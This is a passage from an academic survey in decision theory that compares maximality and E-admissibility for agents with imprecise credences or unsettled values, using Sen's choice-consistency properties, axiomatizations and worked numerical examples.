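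The worry about what the agent ends up holding reflects a more general principle, which Lederman (2023) calls Negative Dominance in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. It forbids preferring one lottery to another unless some outcome of the first is preferable to some outcome of the second. Suppose a consumer wants more apples and more oranges but cannot say how many apples an orange is worth. A lottery offers an even chance of gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or of gaining four oranges and losing two apples. On average the consumer gains one of each, which is an improvement. But the consumer will get only one of the two results and prefers neither to keeping what they have, so Negative Dominance forbids preferring the lottery. Lederman proves that this principle conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes,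 and develops a theory that gives up Independence.

If f and g count as the "outcomes" of the coin toss, the same reasoning forbids preferring the toss to h, but this is not a promising defence of maximality. Negative Dominance, as Lederman states it, concerns final outcomes, and the toss may end in a payoff of 1, which the agent does prefer to 0.4. An agent that extends the principle to cover f and g also abandons maximality, which ranks the toss above h. The principle may also rule out too much. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) combines it with a principle about the good of individuals to argue that several kinds of incompleteness in value are impossible, though the paper also grants that the two principles conflict in some infinite cases even when values are complete.

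The worry does show that a verdict on a coin toss between options need not carry over to the options themselves. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* gives an example where the verdicts differ under both rules. One gamble pays 2 in the first state and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third option pays 1 in both. If the agent has not ruled out any probability for the first state, both rules permit all three. But a fair coin toss between the two gambles has an expected value of 0 in each state, so both rules forbid it when the sure payment of 1 is available.

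### The case for allowing h

Bradley rejects the requirement that Seidenfeld and colleagues call Mixing, which says that an option is permissible only if it would still be permissible after every mixture of the available options was added to the menu. If the agent is choosing among f, g and h, it is hard to see why it should matter what would be permissible on a larger menu.

A defender of maximality can add that a reason for rejecting h should identify an option the agent prefers to h. The agent can say that f or g is better than h, but not which one, so it cannot claim that taking either instead of h is an improvement. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2021) shows that a theory of choice can allow such rejections. It interprets rejecting an option to mean that the agent strictly prefers at least one alternative, without specifying which.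 This makes E-admissibility intelligible, but it does not require anyone to reject h.

Another argument for h is that an agent can be right to choose an option while certain that it will not turn out best. If P(E) is 0.5, a sure payment of 0.6 has the highest expected utility, even though either f or g is bound to pay more. If it is no objection to the sure payment that in every state one rival or another does better, it is unclear why it should be an objection to h that under every probability function one rival or another does better.

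The two cases differ because some weighting of the states makes the sure 0.6 best, while no weighting of the functions in the credal set makes h best. Any weighted average of those functions gives E a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and h is not best anywhere in that range. This answer seems to me decisive against the analogy, but it depends on the credal set being convex. For the agent that has ruled out the values from 0.4 to 0.6, equal weights on 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.5, and a sure payment of 0.55 is best there.

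The most natural reason for choosing h is caution. Either f or g might have an expected utility of only 0.25, while h has 0.4 under every function. Option h also falls short of the best option by at most 0.35, when P(E) is 0.25 or 0.75, while f and g fall short by 0.5 at opposite ends of the range. Bradley describes a rule that minimizes this largest shortfall, and it selects h from this menu.

This caution must be a dislike of not knowing how good a gamble is, since the utilities already reflect any ordinary dislike of risk. Levi applies his security test only after h has been ruled out, and someone who thinks caution matters may find this order arbitrary. Γ-maximin puts caution first and requires h. Maximality lets the agent choose whether to be cautious, which is an attraction if one thinks that reasonable people can differ about this. But the same caution would favour the coin toss over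 h if the toss were available, since the toss's expected utility never drops below 0.5 and its largest shortfall is 0.25.

Bradley defends maximality as a necessary but not sufficient condition on reasonable choice, because it permits some options that look plainly foolish. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a penny in any case. Maximality permits the second bet because it is better by a penny if the coin always lands heads or never does. E-admissibility permits it for the same reason, so although it is stricter about h, it does not exclude the most foolish-looking options. But if maximality is only a first filter, defending it does not show that h is reasonable, only that a later test must identify h's defects.

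### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a statistical result from the 1940s, applies similar geometry to policies that specify what to do after each possible observation. Each policy has an expected utility in each state of the world. If there are finitely many states and the agent may mix policies, any policy that is not weakly dominated maximizes expected utility under some probability function. A policy that is best under no probability function is therefore weakly dominated, though perhaps only by a mixture.

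The expected utilities in the two states are (1, 0) for f, (0, 1) for g and (0.4, 0.4) for h. A fair coin toss between f and g has (0.5, 0.5), so it dominates h whatever the credal set is. The theorem is about dominance in every state, whereas Schervish and colleagues' result is about higher expected utility under every probability function the agent has not ruled out.

Some supporters of standard expected utility theory regard the theorem as strong evidence against maximality. Any policy that avoids domination could have come from a single probability function, so they see little point in a rule that also allows other policies. Supporters of credal sets reply that the theorem shows only how one could describe the agent's behaviour afterwards. An agent may avoid domination without ever having believed the probabilities that fit its actions, and the theorem does not identify which probabilities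 it should have believed.

Whoever is right, the theorem does little to help choose between maximality and E-admissibility. If the menu lacks mixtures, the theorem does not apply, and no available option dominates h. If the menu includes them, both rules forbid h. An agent that follows maximality may end up with a dominated policy over a series of choices, including when it chooses h repeatedly. But so may an agent that follows E-admissibility, because it can rely on different functions for different choices.

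### Paying for irrelevant information

Seidenfeld has proposed a test in which one option is to pay for a coin toss that decides between the other options. De Bock and de Cooman illustrate it with a patient in a Brussels hospital and two possible treatments, whose results depend only on the patient's condition. A third option is to pay a small fee to learn something about the weather at the South Pole, and to give one treatment or the other depending on the answer. Seidenfeld holds that if the weather has nothing to do with the patient's condition, nobody should choose the third option, however small the fee.

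E-admissibility passes this test as long as every function in the credal set treats the weather and the patient's condition as independent. Under any such function, the third course is worth a weighted average of the two treatments' values, minus the fee, so at least one treatment is better. Maximality can fail the test. Suppose the treatments are f and g, the two weather outcomes are equally likely under every function, and the fee is 0.1. The third course is then worth 0.4 under every function, as h is, and neither f nor g beats it under all of them.

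De Bock and de Cooman prove a general result about a family of rules that includes both maximality and E-admissibility. Each rule uses a collection of convex, closed credal sets and permits an option if it is maximal for at least one of them. The rule is maximality when the collection has only one credal set, and E-admissibility when each set contains a single function.

Suppose one set in the collection contained two functions that assigned different probabilities to E. We could then construct two bets on E such that one function ranks the third course above the first bet and the other ranks it above the second. Neither bet would beat the third course under every function in that set, so the rule would permit the third course if the fee were small enough. To pass Seidenfeld's test, all the functions in each set must therefore assign the same exact probability to E, and the agent's choices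 about E then follow E-admissibility.

This argument requires only one irrelevant variable, provided that the agent would bet on it either way at some positive price. For example, the variable could be a coin toss in Ghent that has no bearing on what Seidenfeld has for breakfast. An agent that accepts the test for that coin must use E-admissibility when it bets on the breakfast. Bradley's complaint about options that are not on the menu does not apply here, because the agent can choose the paid coin toss.

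Even so, De Bock and de Cooman report that at least one of them is not convinced by the test. If the agent cannot compare f and g, it is unclear why it should have to prefer one of them to the third course just because the weather is irrelevant. The doubt is reasonable, since anyone who accepts h has little reason to accept a test that forbids an option with the same expected utilities. But paying to consult irrelevant weather seems foolish in a way that taking a sure 0.4 does not. A defender of h who agrees would have to appeal to the difference in payoffs, since h yields 0.4 for certain while the third course yields either 0.9 or a loss of 0.1. Maximality by itself gives no weight to that difference, so the defence also needs a principle of caution.

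## Consistency when the menu changes

E-admissibility permits h when the only alternative is f, and when the only alternative is g, but forbids h when both are available. One way to judge this pattern is to ask how the options a rule permits should change as options are added to or removed from a menu. Sen formulated three relevant properties. Below, C(A) is the set of options that a rule permits from menu A.

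- Property α: an option that is permissible on a menu stays permissible when other options are removed. If x ∈ C(B), A ⊆ B and x ∈ A, then x ∈ C(A).
- Property β: if two options are both permissible on a menu, then after new options arrive either both are still permissible or neither is. If x, y ∈ C(A) and A ⊆ B, then x ∈ C(B) if and only if y ∈ C(B).
- Property γ: an option that is permissible on each of two menus is permissible on the menu that combines them. If x ∈ C(A) and x ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A ∪ B).

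Bradley illustrates α with a diner who orders chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken. When the waiter says that the fish has run out, the diner switches to steak.

Both rules satisfy α, which requires that an option permitted on a menu stay permitted when other options are removed. Under E-admissibility, an option that is best according to some probability function is still best according to that function on the smaller menu. Under maximality, an option that no rival beats is still unbeaten when some rivals are removed. Maximality also satisfies γ, which requires that an option permitted on both menu A and menu B be permitted on the combined menu, because if nothing in A or B beats an option, nothing in the combined menu does.

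A few small menus illustrate the failures. Let f+ be f with 0.1 added to its payoff in each state, and let P(E) again lie between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Menu | Maximality | E-admissibility | E-admissibility, then security | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, g | f, g | f, g | f, g | f, g |
| f, h | f, h | f, h | h | h |
| g, h | g, h | g, h | h | h |
| f, g, h | f, g, h | f, g | f, g | h |
| f, g, f+ | g, f+ | g, f+ | f+ | f+ |

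Both rules fail β. They permit f and g when those are the only options, but adding f+ makes f impermissible and leaves g permissible. Option f+ is worth 0.1 more than f under every probability function, so f is ruled out. When P(E) is 0.25, however, f+ is worth only 0.35 and g is worth 0.75, so g remains permissible. Chang's example of two careers has the same pattern, since a small improvement to one career does not settle the choice.

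E-admissibility also fails γ, as its verdicts on h show. Seidenfeld reported in 2004 that E-admissibility satisfies α and fails the other two properties.

### Adding a security test

Levi's full rule, which applies the security test to the E-admissible options, also fails α. In the table, it permits f from the three-way menu but not from the menu of f and h. Bradley gives a case in which the agent's choice switches completely. A coin has an unknown bias, and the agent has not ruled out any value for the chance of heads.

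| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| v | −1 | 8 | −1 |

If only t and u are available, both are E-admissible and the security test selects u. If v is also available, u is never best, because at least one of t and v is always worth 4.2 or more. The security test then selects t over v. Like the diner, the agent switches from u to t because of an option it does not take.

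Γ-maximin satisfies all three properties because it gives each option a score that does not depend on the menu. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, recall Sen's result that α and β together characterize maximization of a single utility function. Walley's version of the security test, which amounts to Γ-maximin, avoids Levi's problem, but an agent that always applies it violates Independence.

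### Choosing in stages

Someone with a long menu may want to split it into parts, choose within each part, and then choose among the survivors. A rule is path independent if this always gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once:

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

Both rules have this property when menus are finite.

For E-admissibility, suppose x is best on the whole menu under P. Then x is best under P in whichever part contains it, so it survives, and it is also best under P among the survivors. Conversely, suppose x is best among the survivors under P. Since the menu is finite, some option y is best on the whole menu under P. Then y survives its own part, so x does at least as well as y under P, which makes x best on the whole menu too.

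Under maximality, an option that nothing on the whole menu beats survives both stages. Conversely, an option x cannot survive both stages if some y on the whole menu beats it. If another option beats y, we can move to that option and repeat until we reach one that nothing beats. This must end because the menu is finite and "beats" is transitive. The final option also beats x, and it survives the first stage, so x cannot survive the second.

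This argument requires a finite menu. If the menu consists of every sure payment below 1, each option has a better one, so both rules forbid every option.

Path independence also requires the agent to carry forward every permissible option. Suppose an agent that follows E-admissibility takes h from the menu of f and h, and discards f. It may then take h over g, and so end up with an option that E-admissibility forbids when f, g and h are all available.

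*Choice and Market Design* (2021) proves a theorem of Aizerman and Malishevski about rules for choosing from finitely many options. A rule is path independent exactly when there is a list of rankings such that, from any menu, the rule permits the options that come top in at least one ranking, and no others. E-admissibility has a similar form, but the theorem covers maximality as well. Every maximal option is therefore best by some ranking, so requiring only that a choice be best by some standard does not favour E-admissibility over maximality.

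The difference is in the kind of ranking involved. A ranking that permits h must place it above both f and g. If the ranking satisfies Independence, it must also place h above a fair coin toss between f and g. But the agent already prefers the toss, which has higher expected utility than h under every function in the credal set. A ranking that permits h must therefore either violate Independence or contradict that preference. Levi's demand is compelling only to someone who thinks each ranking should itself be an expected-utility ranking.

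### Pairs and whole menus

Maximality is binary in De Bock's sense, which means that an option is permissible on a menu exactly when it is permissible in a two-way choice against each rival. Any rule that satisfies α and γ is binary on finite menus. By α, an option permissible on the whole menu is permissible in every pair that includes it. By γ, an option permissible in all those pairs is still permissible when they are combined one at a time. E-admissibility is not binary because it does not satisfy γ.

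An agent's choices between pairs of options therefore determine all its choices under maximality, but not under E-admissibility. For example, one agent's credal set might contain every value of P(E) from 0.25 to 0.75, and another's only the two endpoints. The difference between two options' expected utilities is linear in P(E), so one option beats another throughout the range exactly when it does so at both endpoints. The two agents therefore agree about every pair, and under maximality the same options are permissible for both on every menu.

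Both agents now choose among f, g and a sure payment of 0.6. Under E-admissibility, the agent with the full range may take the sure payment, because it is best when P(E) is 0.5. The other agent may not take it, because under each of its two probability functions, one of f and g is worth 0.75.

### Is menu dependence a fault?

Bradley argues that failing γ is a fault but failing β is not. Property β makes sense if the agent judges all options on a single scale. If f and g are permissible because they tie for first place, any new option that rules out one should rule out the other. There is no reason to expect this if they are permissible because the agent cannot compare them. Bradley seems right about β, but the point favors neither rule, because both fail β.

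The case for γ is that someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be willing to choose steak when all three are available. Bradley counts E-admissibility's violation of γ as a reason to prefer maximality.

A defender of E-admissibility can reply that the diner probably chooses steak both times because they like it, while the agent has a different reason for each choice of h. It may take h over f because E might be unlikely, and h over g because E might be likely. No single probability supports both choices. On this view, that is why h is impermissible on the combined menu and also why γ fails, so the failure is not separate evidence against E-admissibility. Someone who already finds h reasonable will still count the failure against the rule.

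Failures of α are harder to excuse. Bradley borrows an example from the economist Robert Sugden in which the faster of two racing cars wins head-to-head, but the more manoeuvrable one wins when there are more cars on the track. Bradley uses the example against β, but it is a failure of α, because the car that wins in the larger field loses in the smaller one. This failure is sensible because the other cars affect how well each car does. In the choice among t, u and v, however, adding v changes neither the payoffs of t and u nor the evidence about the coin.

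*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) describes a model that helps explain the choices of Levi's agent. The decision maker has their own preference and a set of "justifiable" preferences, and picks their favourite among the options that are best under at least one justifiable preference. The justification may differ from menu to menu. Levi's agent would like the security of u, and can justify choosing it over t by saying that heads may be unlikely. Once v is available, anyone who thinks heads that unlikely should choose v instead, so this justification fails. This explains why the agent switches to t, but t is still less secure than u, and both were available all along.

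### What choices can reveal about beliefs

Because E-admissibility responds to whole menus, the options it permits give more information about the agent's beliefs than those maximality permits. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane 2010) studies "coherent choice functions", rules that permit exactly the options that are best under at least one probability-utility pair in some fixed set. E-admissibility is the special case in which the set combines a convex set of probability functions with a convex set of utility functions.

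They prove that, with utilities settled, any two different sets of probability functions lead to different permissions on some finite menu. The proof constructs a menu that tests whether the agent's set contains a particular function p. If p gives every state a positive probability, the menu is as follows:

- a sure payment equal to the smallest probability that p gives to any state
- for each state, a bet that pays this amount divided by the state's probability under p if the state occurs, and nothing otherwise.

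Under p, every option on the menu has the same expected utility, so an agent whose set contains p may choose any of them. Any other probability function gives at least one state a higher probability than p does, which makes the bet on that state worth more than the sure payment. The sure payment is therefore permissible only if p is in the set.

De Bock mentions someone who is convinced that a coin is unfair. Suppose this person has ruled out only a 0.5 chance of heads. The menu that tests for 0.5 contains a bet of 1 on heads, a bet of 1 on tails and a sure payment of 0.5. E-admissibility forbids the sure payment, because under each remaining probability one of the bets is worth more. Maximality permits it, because neither bet is worth more under every remaining probability.

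Levi would object that this person's credal set has a hole and so is not convex. Example 3 in Schervish and colleagues avoids the objection by using two convex sets that differ in a single point. The example has three states, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and three options.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
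| c | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂ |

In both credal sets, p₁ is at most 1/3 and p₂ is at most 2p₁. The sets have an edge where p₂ equals 2p₁. The smaller set includes only the part of this edge where p₁ is greater than 0.2. The larger set also includes the point D, where the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. (The paper prints D as (0.2, 0.2, 0.4), which does not add up to 1.)

Option c does at least as well as a only on the edge, where c is worth exactly 0.2. On that edge, c does at least as well as b only if p₁ is 0.2 or less. D meets both conditions, and no point in the smaller set does. Under E-admissibility, c is therefore permissible if and only if the credal set includes D.

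Maximality permits c in both cases because no other option is better than c at every point. On the edge, c is worth more than a wherever p₁ is above 0.2. It is also worth more than b at some points, such as p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.15, where c is worth 0.15 and b is worth 0.1.

Maximality cannot distinguish the two sets on any other menu either. Adding D could change a pairwise comparison only if one option beat another everywhere in the smaller set but not at D. The two options would then tie along a straight line that touched the larger set only at D. But the only line through D that does not cut through the larger set runs along the edge, which also contains points in both sets. Allowing mixtures makes no difference, since no mixture of a and b beats c throughout the smaller set. This is why Walley's theorem needs the credal set to be closed.

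Schervish and colleagues then use variants of c to work out which other points on the edge belong to each set. They drop the minus sign from −1.8 in these variants, but even with it restored, the variants could not show which points belong, because the verdicts would be the same whichever points between the ends of the edge belonged. One can test each point with the menu from Seidenfeld and colleagues. For D, it consists of a, b and two bets that each pay 0.5, one on state 2 and the other on state 3.

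These tests can require an exact payment. With the unfair coin, only a sure payment of exactly 0.5 shows whether the agent has ruled out a probability of 0.5. A payment of 0.49 is impermissible either way, and a payment of 0.51 is permissible either way. Wide gaps in a credal set are much easier to detect. For the agent that allowed only probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, any sure payment from 0.5 up to but not including 0.75 would expose the gap. An observer also needs to know which options the agent regards as permissible, because the agent may never pick some of them.

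### Axioms for each rule

An axiomatic characterization lists conditions that a rule satisfies and that no other kind of rule does. Seidenfeld and colleagues give four groups of axioms for coherent choice functions:

1. Adding options never makes an impermissible option permissible, and neither does deleting other impermissible options. For finite menus, these two conditions together are equivalent to path independence.
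2. Independence holds for comparisons between sets of options, and the rule satisfies Mixing, the condition on mixtures that Bradley rejects.
3. Permissions satisfy a continuity condition as menus converge to a limit.
4. If an option gives way to one that weakly dominates it, other impermissible options stay impermissible.

Every coherent choice function satisfies these axioms. Conversely, any rule that satisfies them can be represented by a set of probability-utility pairs, although the utilities may vary slightly from state to state. Γ-maximin fails Independence, and maximality fails Mixing.

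De Bock starts from a core common to both rules and adds one axiom for each. As in his work with de Cooman, rejecting an option means that some other option on the menu is better, without specifying which. He adds that the other option must be better by some positive amount, which the agent need not know. "Better" obeys a few principles, such as that a sure gain is better than nothing and that a combination of two improvements is also an improvement. A rule that fits this interpretation is called Archimedean.

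An Archimedean rule that satisfies a version of the condition on mixtures is E-admissibility for some set of probability functions. An Archimedean rule that is binary is maximality for some such set. A rule with all three properties maximizes expected utility under a single probability function.

De Bock also proves that the two rules agree on every finite menu only if the credal set contains just one function. If two functions in the set give an event different probabilities, f and g can be bets for and against the event at odds midway between those probabilities, and h can be paying a small enough fee to avoid betting.

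An agent who has unsettled beliefs and accepts De Bock's core axioms must therefore give up either pairwise choice or the condition on mixtures. The axioms make the disagreement precise but do not resolve it, because anyone who finds h acceptable will already doubt the condition on mixtures.

### Between unanimity and justifiability

Recent work studies the preferences behind pairwise choices. The economist Truman Bewley studied preferences that require the agreement of every function in the credal set, as in the reply to Raleigh. In 2011, Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper proposed requiring the agreement of only one function, and called the resulting preferences justifiable. Maximality permits exactly the options that are justifiably at least as good as each rival.

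Bewley's preferences are transitive but usually incomplete. Justifiable preferences are complete, but they usually violate transitivity. For example, when P(E) ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, a sure 0.3 is justifiably at least as good as f, and f is justifiably at least as good as a sure 0.7, but a sure 0.3 is worse than a sure 0.7.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a family of preferences that includes both kinds. The agent is like someone with several advisers, each with a credal set. It counts one option as at least as good as another if at least one adviser finds it so under every probability function in that adviser's set. Nakamura and Yanagita examine what follows if these preferences are complete, or if they satisfy a weak form of transitivity that rules out reversals like the one between 0.3 and 0.7.

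Two advisers are enough to show how the conditions pull apart:

| Advisers' ranges for P(E) | Sure payments that f is at least as good as | Sure payments at least as good as f | Complete? | Avoids reversals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.4 to 0.75 | Up to 0.4 | 0.5 or more | No | Yes |
| 0.25 to 0.4, and 0.6 to 0.75 | Up to 0.6 | 0.4 or more | Yes | No |
| 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.75 | Up to 0.5 | 0.5 or more | Yes | Yes |

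Nakamura and Yanagita prove that the agent avoids reversals exactly when the sets of every two advisers overlap or touch. With only two states, an agent that meets both conditions must maximize expected utility under a single probability function. In the last row, that function gives E a probability of 0.5.

The conditions are less restrictive when there are three states. Suppose the agent consults three probability functions and follows the majority. This rule belongs to the same family, with one adviser for each pair of functions. The agent can compare any two options and never prefers a smaller sure payment to a larger one, but it can still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in Condorcet's voting paradox.

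Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) study a leader who offers menus to a group whose members make different predictions. They characterize unanimity and justifiability rules for preferences over whole menus.

The order of "for some" and "for all" does not matter for preferences between two options. Nakamura and Yanagita show that any preference in their family can also be described in the opposite order, using a different collection of credal sets. With three or more options, the order of the quantifiers separates maximality from E-admissibility, so we cannot tell which of the two rules an agent follows from its preferences between two options.

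## Applying the rules to unsettled values

Both rules also apply to an agent that knows what its options will bring about but has not settled how to value the results. We only have to replace the credal set with a utility set. Let u(x) be the utility of option x under function u, or its expected utility if x is a lottery with known chances.

- x is maximal if, for every rival y on the menu, there is a u in the utility set such that u(x) ≥ u(y).
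- x is E-admissible if there is a u in the utility set such that, for every rival y on the menu, u(x) ≥ u(y).

### Value commitments

In 1936, John Dewey and James Tufts distinguished people who know what is right but struggle to do it from people who have not worked out how to reconcile their values. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), they thought the second group needs reflection rather than strength of will, but they offered no formal account of how such people should choose. Levi later supplied one, which holds that an agent who must choose before it has had time to reconcile its values can still choose rationally if the option it takes is admissible, even if it is not optimal.

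In Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986), a value commitment is a constraint on how an agent may evaluate its options. Someone who has promised to repay a debt must rank paying in cash and paying by cheque above not paying. The promise leaves the ranking of cash and cheque open rather than making them equally good. The debtor's utility set may therefore contain some functions that rank cash higher and others that rank cheque higher, but all of them rank not paying last.

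### When the agent has only a ranking

Sometimes an agent can rank some of its options but has no view about how much better one is than another. A completion of such a ranking is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every preference and every tie and fills in the gaps. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe someone who cannot rank a picnic against bowling, even after learning that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. This person does prefer the cheaper picnic to the dearer one. Leaving out ties, there are three completions:

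- cheaper picnic, dearer picnic, bowling
- cheaper picnic, bowling, dearer picnic
- bowling, cheaper picnic, dearer picnic.

The cheaper picnic and bowling each rank first at least once, and the more expensive picnic never does, so E-admissibility permits only the first two. Maximality gives the same result, because the more expensive picnic is the only option that another option beats.

Levi notes that with finitely many options and only a bare ranking, a rule that requires an option to be best under some completion of the ranking is the same rule as maximality. If the agent prefers y to x, every completion puts y above x, so x is never best. If the agent prefers nothing to x, we can put x at the top, together with any options that tie with it, and fill in the remaining gaps in any consistent way.

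Levi does not think this reconciles the two rules, because it ignores everything in the utility functions except how they rank the available options.

### Strong maximality

The match between maximality and completions depends on transitive preferences. Richard Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rational agents with incomplete preferences need not have transitive ones. (He is not the Bradley who wrote *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*.) In the paper's example, a teacher knows only the range each student's marks fall in.

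| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another at a subject only if their ranges of marks do not overlap. Ann ranks above Bob because she is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol.

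If the teacher has one prize to give, maximality permits giving it to Ann or Carol but not to Bob, even though the teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally. Richard Bradley's alternative, strong maximality, removes this mismatch. The agent eliminates every option that some other option beats, then every option that ties with an eliminated one, and continues until nothing more can be eliminated. Bob is eliminated first, then Carol because she ties with him, so Ann gets the prize.

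Richard Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, this procedure always leaves something to choose exactly when the preferences are "Suzumura consistent", meaning that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. When they are, strong maximality permits exactly the options that come top in some completion of the agent's preferences over the menu. A completion must keep ties, so an option that ties with a beaten option cannot come top.

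Strong maximality and maximality are the same rule when preferences are transitive. If an agent prefers one option to another only when every function in its utility set agrees, its preferences are transitive, so strong maximality changes nothing for it, although Sami Petersen has adapted the rule for sequences of choices. The teacher's tie between Bob and Carol is also doubtful. When two candidates are each better in one respect, that is usually a sign that they are incomparable, and one more mark in English would not obviously put Bob ahead. If the teacher left Bob and Carol unranked, strong maximality would let the teacher give Carol the prize.

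### When strengths of preference matter

Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different options once the agent's values include how much better one option is than another. Suppose the utility set contains two functions, u1 and u2, and consider two possible values for option C.

| Option | u1 | u2 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C, lower value | 4 | 4 | 4 |
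| C, higher value | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a utility of 4, C is maximal because it is better than B under u1 and better than A under u2. It is not E-admissible, because A is best under u1 and B is best under u2. Including weighted averages of u1 and u2 would not make C E-admissible, because every such average gives A or B a utility of at least 5.

At 6, C is still not best under u1 or u2, but it is best under every average that gives u1 a weight from 0.4 to 0.6. E-admissibility therefore permits C if the utility set includes any of these averages and forbids it otherwise.

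Maximality permits C in either case, because adding averages to a utility set or a credal set cannot change which options beat which. Raising C's utility from 4 to 6 does not change the bare ranking, because C comes second under both functions before and after.

An example in Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) has the same structure as C at 6. A new employee can take a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, or a lottery with equal chances of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The lottery averages $150,000 and 30 days, so an employee who values both money and holiday linearly should prefer the fixed package, but may still be unable to rank it against either of the lottery's outcomes. This preference violates Negative Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson take as a reason to reject that principle.

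Now suppose the employee can choose any of the three packages directly. If the utility set contains only two functions, one that counts only money and one that counts only holiday, the fixed package is never best. But it is best if a day of holiday is worth between about $1,333 and $3,000. It would be odd for someone torn between money and leisure to rule out those values, which supports including averages of the two functions in the set.

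### Should the utility set include averages?

Levi argues that credal sets should be convex because an agent suspending judgement should not exclude possible compromises in advance. The same argument can be applied to values. It is strong for pay and holiday, which people trade off all the time. It is weaker for someone torn between two moral codes, who may think that one of them is correct and that a blend of the two has no authority.

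An agent can include all the weighted averages of u1 and u2 without deciding how a unit of u1 compares with a unit of u2. The unit of each utility function is arbitrary, and doubling every figure under u1 would change the equal-weight average. But the full set of weighted averages would still produce the same rankings, because halving the weight on u1 relative to u2 cancels the doubling.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane reject convexity as a general requirement, and their clearest example concerns beliefs. A patient may have an allergy, and two experts disagree about how likely that is. The experts also disagree about the weather, but both think it has no bearing on the allergy. Treatment T1 works if the patient has no allergy, and T2 works if the patient has one. Plan T3 is to pay a fee of 0.01 to learn the weather, then give T1 if it is cloudy and T2 if it is sunny.

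| Plan | Expected utility, expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the experts' probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

T3 is best only under the average of the two experts' probability functions. Expert 1 gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine 0.2, and expert 2 gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both experts treat the allergy and sunshine as independent, but averaging their functions makes the two correlated. The allergy then has a probability of 0.5 overall but 0.56 if it is sunny. Maximality permits paying for the irrelevant weather report whether the credal set contains only the experts' two functions or must be convex. E-admissibility permits it only if the set must be convex.

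This is a good objection to requiring convexity for beliefs, but it does not apply to an agent with settled beliefs and unsettled values. Such an agent has a single probability function, so averaging its utility functions cannot create a correlation between events, and the average preserves every preference the functions share.

### Unsettled beliefs and values together

Levi's cross-product rule pairs every permissible probability function with every permissible utility function. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish objected in 1989 that the rule can eliminate preferences that the agent's original positions share.

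For example, suppose an agent is torn between two positions, each with its own beliefs and values. On a scale where winning nothing is worth 0 and a grand prize is worth 1, a smaller prize is worth 0.2 under u1 and 0.8 under u2. Event E has probability 0.8 under p1 and 0.2 under p2. The agent can choose either a bet that pays the smaller prize if E happens or a ticket with a 0.2 chance of the grand prize.

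| Probability and utility functions | Bet | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| p1 with u1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| p2 with u2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| p1 with u2 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| p2 with u1 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Average of p1 and p2 with average of u1 and u2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The ticket has higher expected utility under both original pairs, so if the agent considers only those two, maximality and E-admissibility both forbid the bet. Under the cross-product rule, the agent must also consider p1 with u2, and both rules then permit the bet. Maximality therefore depends on which pairs of probability and utility functions the agent allows, even though averaging utilities does not affect it when beliefs are settled.

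Averaging the two positions' expected utilities directly would keep the bet's value at 0.16 and preserve their agreement. But the smaller prize would then be worth 0.32 if E happens and 0.68 if it does not, even though both positions treat its value as independent of E. Levi reports a general result that the cross-product rule cannot hold if the agent's preferences are exactly those shared by two such positions that differ in both probabilities and utilities. Later work extended this to any finite number of positions.

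Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore let an agent use any set of probability-utility pairs, including sets that are not convex or that leave out some combinations. Levi (1999), in *Value commitments, value conflict, and the separability of belief and value*, replies that the disagreement is about how separable beliefs and values are. If they are fully separable, whatever makes p1 permissible has nothing to do with values, and there is no reason to forbid combining p1 with u2.

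Which side is right seems to depend on what the pairs represent. If they represent the views of two advisers, combining one's beliefs with the other's values gives a position neither holds, and there is little reason to let that position override their agreement. If they represent one agent's open questions about unrelated matters, such as the weather and the merits of two careers, it would be strange for the answer to one question to restrict the answer to the other.

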